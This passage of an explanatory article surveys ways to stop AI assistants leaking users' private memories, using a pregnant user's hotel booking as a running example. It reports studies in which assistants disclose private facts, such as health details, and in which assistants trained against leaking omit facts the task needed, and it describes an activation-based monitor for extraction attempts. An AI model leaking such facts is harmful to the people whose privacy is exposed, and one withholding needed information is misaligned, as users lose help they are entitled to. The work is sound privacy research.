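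A filter that needs less computation compares each note with the request and drops any note that is not similar enough in meaning. Hannoon and colleagues tried this on PersistBench. Irrelevant notes affected 24% of answers, down from 56%, but the models failed to use helpful notes properly 71% of the time, up from 23%. Similarity in meaning is a poor guide to whether a note is needed. "Ten weeks pregnant" has little in common with "order dinner for me", but it affects what Maya can eat.

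### Tying each memory to the people who heard it

Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposed a rule that doesn't require anyone to judge how sensitive a fact is. The software records who was in the conversation when a fact came up. Later, before the model reads anything, the software checks who can see the current conversation and passes on a fact only if

$$V \subseteq A$$

where $V$ is the set of people who can see the conversation now and $A$ is the set who were there when the assistant recorded the fact. In words, everyone present must have been present the first time. If the software can't tell who is present, the model gets only public facts.

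The rule can be too strict. If Maya tells her sister and her mother about the pregnancy in separate chats that include the assistant, the assistant cannot mention it in a chat with both of them, even though both know. Liu accepts this because working out who knows what would reintroduce guesswork.

*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) extended the rule to notes that the assistant derives from other notes. A summary of several facts is available only to people who heard all of them. If the assistant works out from Maya's pregnancy that she needs fully cooked food, that note stays as private as the pregnancy. Maya can let one group see a specific fact, but that permission does not cover anything the assistant derives from it.

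Liu ran this version on 10,000 invented conversation histories. None of the 200,000 texts the software assembled for the model contained a forbidden fact, compared with 82% of the texts from a system that selected notes by relevance alone. The result of zero follows from the rule, so the test mainly shows that the software applied the rule correctly.

The usefulness results are more informative. The software found 97% of the relevant facts that the people present were entitled to see. Selecting by relevance alone found only 67%, because facts about other people took up some of the limited space. However, this measure leaves out anything Maya had told only her assistant but would have been happy to tell the hotel.

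The rule also has a gap that affects Maya's booking. When she talks to the assistant alone, the rule counts only her as present, so the model receives everything. If the assistant then emails the hotel from the same conversation, the model already has the information about her pregnancy, and Liu's system does not control actions such as sending an email. A developer could close the gap by counting the hotel as present whenever the assistant writes to it. That would withhold all four of Maya's health facts from the model, along with harmless preferences such as a quiet room, until she allowed them.

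### Sorting memories under headings

Hannoon and colleagues' own remedy keeps all the notes, but a model sorts them under headings such as health, employment and schedule before the assistant reads them. When the sorting model could add its own headings, the share of answers affected by irrelevant memories fell by an average of 8.8 percentage points across seven models. Failures to use a helpful memory also fell slightly, from 23.3% to 20.7%.

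The remedy needs only an extra step to sort the notes, but assistants still failed nearly half of the deliberately hard test questions. Sorting worked worst for memories that belong under several headings, such as Maya's pregnancy, which affects her health, her leave from work, her travel and her meals.

### Reasoning about norms before filling in a form

Sometimes the model has to see a sensitive fact to do its job. Ghalebikesabi, Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2024), in *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants*, tested whether a model does better when it first reasons about privacy norms. Their assistants filled in 14 kinds of online form, such as a bank account application, for invented people. Eight human raters had judged which items each form needed.

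The simplest assistant was told to fill in the form and leave out anything inappropriate. Another version added a supervisor, a separate model call for each box. The supervisor stated who would receive the information, whom it was about, what it was for and which norms applied. It then decided whether to fill the box, leave it blank or ask the user.

With Gemini Ultra, the simple assistant filled in 21% of the boxes it should have left blank, and correctly filled 79% of those the form needed. With the supervisor, these figures were 1% and 86%. With a supervisor that only answered yes or no, they were 3% and 82%, so most of the benefit came from having a separate check, and reasoning about norms added a little. An assistant with no privacy protection filled 94% of all boxes correctly, which suggests that caution still made the assistant worse at filling in forms.

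Forms are easier than emails because each box is for one piece of information. When Maya's assistant emails a hotel, it has to decide which subjects to raise.

### Training the model to be discreet

Training could build better judgment into the model itself. *It Takes Two* presents a method called SELFCI, which starts from a definition of a perfectly discreet model:

$$\pi(\cdot \mid A, D, T) = \pi(\cdot \mid A, T)$$

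Here $T$ is the task, $A$ is the set of facts the task needs, $D$ is the set of facts the reply should leave out, and $\pi$ gives the probability of each possible reply. The equation requires the model to write as if it had never seen $D$, which is also the condition a control run checks. A model that met this condition would leave no clue, stated or unstated, to the private facts.

Training a model directly towards this condition made it leave out facts the task needed. SELFCI instead uses two copies of the model as teachers. One copy reads explanations of why the task needs certain facts, and the other reads explanations of why the remaining facts don't belong. The model writes these explanations itself, from examples that already have labels. It then learns to prefer words that both copies find likely:

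$$\pi_{\text{target}} \propto \pi_{\text{share}}^{1/2}\;\pi_{\text{withhold}}^{1/2}$$

Suppose the sharing copy gives "pregnant" a 40% chance of being the next word and the withholding copy gives it 1%. The word's score is $\sqrt{0.40 \times 0.01}$, or about 6%. A word to which both copies give 30% scores 30%, well above the score for "pregnant".

In the CIMemories rerun, the small Qwen model's leaks reached about 26% after 48 tasks without SELFCI training, but stayed under 5% with it. On the method's main test, training raised the share of replies containing no private fact from 58% to 85%, while the share containing every needed fact fell slightly, from 65.8% to 64.1%. But on PrivacyLens, which has the model complete tasks with tools such as email, the trained model still leaked in 47% of cases, down from 57%.

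The examples used for SELFCI came with labels written by a model. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, asked people instead. They had 599 participants compare pairs of messages written by AI agents, mark what each one leaked or left out, and explain their preference. In one scenario, an aid worker wants to send a logistics officer a list of households that need extra rations. Claude Opus 4.7 added the children's malnutrition measurements and a mother's swollen legs. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained sent only the names, family sizes and registration numbers. (The list itself lets the officer guess that somebody is malnourished, but he can't deliver the food without it.)

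During training, a judge model compared new replies in pairs, using people's written comments on two earlier replies to the same request. The preferred replies earned a higher reward. Very short replies lost points, because a model could otherwise avoid every leak by saying almost nothing. The table shows how often replies leaked something or left out something relevant, with and without an added privacy instruction.

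| Model | Leaks | Leaks, with instruction | Omissions | Omissions, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.3% | 14.5% | 18.3% | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.1% | 22.8% | 10.8% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.4% | 30.3% | 36.1% | 32.6% |
| Nemotron 4B, untrained | 56.1% | 52.9% | 53.4% | 53.2% |
| Nemotron 4B, trained | 28.6% | 17.8% | 51.2% | 55.5% |

Training halved the small model's leaks without making it omit more, but the model still left something out of half its messages. When the judge was trained on people's preferences and leak labels but not their omission labels, leaks fell slightly further, to 27.8%, while omissions rose to 62.4%. A model trained mainly to avoid leaks will probably learn to withhold too much.

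The instruction takes almost no effort to add and helped all three of the large models, though it also made Claude Opus 4.7 omit more. These rates don't describe ordinary use, since Tamber and colleagues kept only scenarios in which models had leaked. Their participants agreed on only 78% of leak labels, which limits how precisely anyone can train a model to match human judgment. The experiments in *Privacy Collapse* suggest that a company could undo much of this training by later fine-tuning the model on examples of overeager behavior.

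### Watching the model's internal activity

As a model reads text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NeuroFilter*, use them to detect attempts to extract private information. They take activations from prompts with known labels, some hostile and some innocent, and fit a set of weights that separates the two groups. For a new prompt, the filter computes

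$$s = a \cdot w$$

where $a$ is the list of activations and $w$ the list of weights, and raises a flag if $s$ passes a threshold. In a long conversation, it also tracks how far the activations drift from turn to turn, since each question may look harmless by itself.

This check takes much less computing power than having a second model read every message. It suits cases where an insurer's agent keeps asking a hospital's agent for one more detail. But it looks for bad intent in the questions, so it would not catch the leak if an honest hotel asked for Maya's arrival time and her assistant volunteered the pregnancy. Das and Fioretto also found that the signs of a privacy violation differ between contexts, so a filter that works for insurance may need retraining for travel. A false alarm can also do harm, for example by stopping a midwife from asking about Maya's medication. Only someone with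 access to the model's internals can install such a filter, which for ChatGPT means OpenAI.

### Rewriting the reply

A second model can read a finished draft and take out what the recipient doesn't need. Liu argues that this comes too late, because the first model has already read the private fact and the system can't undo that. The objection is strong when the first model can search the web or click on pages before the check. It is weaker for an email, where Maya cares about what the hotel receives rather than what the model has read.

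Removing the word "pregnant" from a draft is easy, but removing clues to a user's pregnancy takes more work. The software could have a guesser try to infer the pregnancy from the draft, then revise the draft whenever the guess is right. It would also need to compare the draft with a control version written without knowledge of the pregnancy. Otherwise, it might delete unrelated details, such as a request for the aisle seat she has always liked.

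Rewriting may remove useful clues, such as Paula's request for a fridge. It can also leave new ones, as when models gave away a secret number by avoiding it. The studies of the other remedies don't measure how well rewriting removes clues, so it is hard to say whether the gain would justify the extra model calls.

### Asking the user

Maya can correct the assistant's mistakes if she sees a message before it goes out. In Bagdasarian and colleagues' design, when an outside party asks for something the filter has held back, the assistant can refer the request to the user, who may release that one fact. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues' supervisor could also ask the user. Their raters left about three in ten combinations of form and item undecided, so an assistant that asked about every unclear item would ask the user roughly two questions for a form with seven boxes.

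People stop reading prompts that rarely matter. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues reported in 2012 that only 17% of the Android users they studied paid attention to permission requests when installing an app. Similarly, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found in a 2006 review that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of safety warnings in prescribing software.

These studies don't establish how many questions an assistant can safely ask, and the limit probably depends on how many of the questions are worth asking. Suppose Maya's assistant sends 40 messages a week, and two of them contain a health fact. If it asks her about every message, 38 of the 40 questions are pointless. If it uses a filter that catches both health messages and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, she gets about four questions a week, half of them useful, and is more likely to read them.

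Standing permissions would further reduce the number of approvals. Maya could let her assistant ask any hotel for fully cooked food without checking with her each time. The permission should expire, because her pregnancy will end and she may not want the assistant to keep acting on it afterwards.

Asking Maya for approval works less well for clues, since she may not notice that a request for cooked food and alcohol-free drinks suggests a pregnancy. The prompt could warn her that the hotel might guess something about her health, but it should not mention the pregnancy on a screen she may be sharing with colleagues.

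To measure when people start approving drafts out of habit, researchers could have volunteers approve drafts over several weeks, insert an unwanted health fact into a few of them, and count how many the volunteers catch when asked for approval more or less often. A high approval rate alone would prove little, because it could mean that the drafts were good or that the volunteers weren't reading them.

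### Maya's dinner

Suppose Maya's hotel serves a set dinner and asks for dietary requirements with the booking. She wants to avoid raw fish, rare meat and unpasteurised cheese. An assistant with no protection against leaks might tell the hotel that she is ten weeks pregnant and would like fully cooked food and alcohol-free drinks.

The table lists predicted effects, based on how each remedy works. The last column is especially uncertain because the studies of these remedies counted facts stated outright or checked what the model received, and did not measure what a reader could guess. The exception is *InferPriv*, which tested a privacy instruction against a guesser. The instruction reduced correct guesses for every model but did not eliminate them.

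| Remedy | What it would remove | Suitable meal? | Harder to guess? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for the task | The pregnancy, unless it counts as dietary | Only if another note mentions food | Yes, if related notes go too |
| Audience rule, counting the hotel as present | Everything she said in private | Only if she allows the request | Yes |
| Headings | Perhaps nothing | Probably | Unlikely |
| Reasoning about norms | The word "pregnant" | Probably | Unlikely if it checks items one by one |
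| Training | The word, and perhaps some clues | Probably | Perhaps |
| Watching internal activity | Nothing, since the hotel's question is fair | Yes | Not here |
| Rewriting | The word, and any clues it recognises | Not if it removes the food request | Perhaps |
| Maya's approval | Whatever she deletes | Yes | Only if she notices the clue |

The filter has trouble with dinner because the stored notes about Maya record that she is pregnant, but not what she eats. If the filter can only pass on whole notes, it must either reveal the pregnancy or give the second model no information about her diet. A better filter would turn the note about her pregnancy into a dietary request that leaves out the reason.

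The request is still a clue, and a second request makes it much stronger. Suppose 3% of the hotel's female guests are pregnant, and 30% of them ask for fully cooked food, compared with 2% of the other women. A woman who asks for it has about a 32% chance of being pregnant. If she also asks for alcohol-free drinks, as 40% of pregnant guests and 10% of the other women do, the chance rises to about 65%, assuming the two requests are otherwise unrelated. Maya can order a soft drink when she sits down, so the assistant should leave drinks out of the booking.

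She may not need to send the food request either. The assistant could ask the hotel for the dinner menu, as any guest might, and let her pick a dish that suits her. If nothing suited her, it could show her a one-line request for fully cooked food and let her decide whether to send it.
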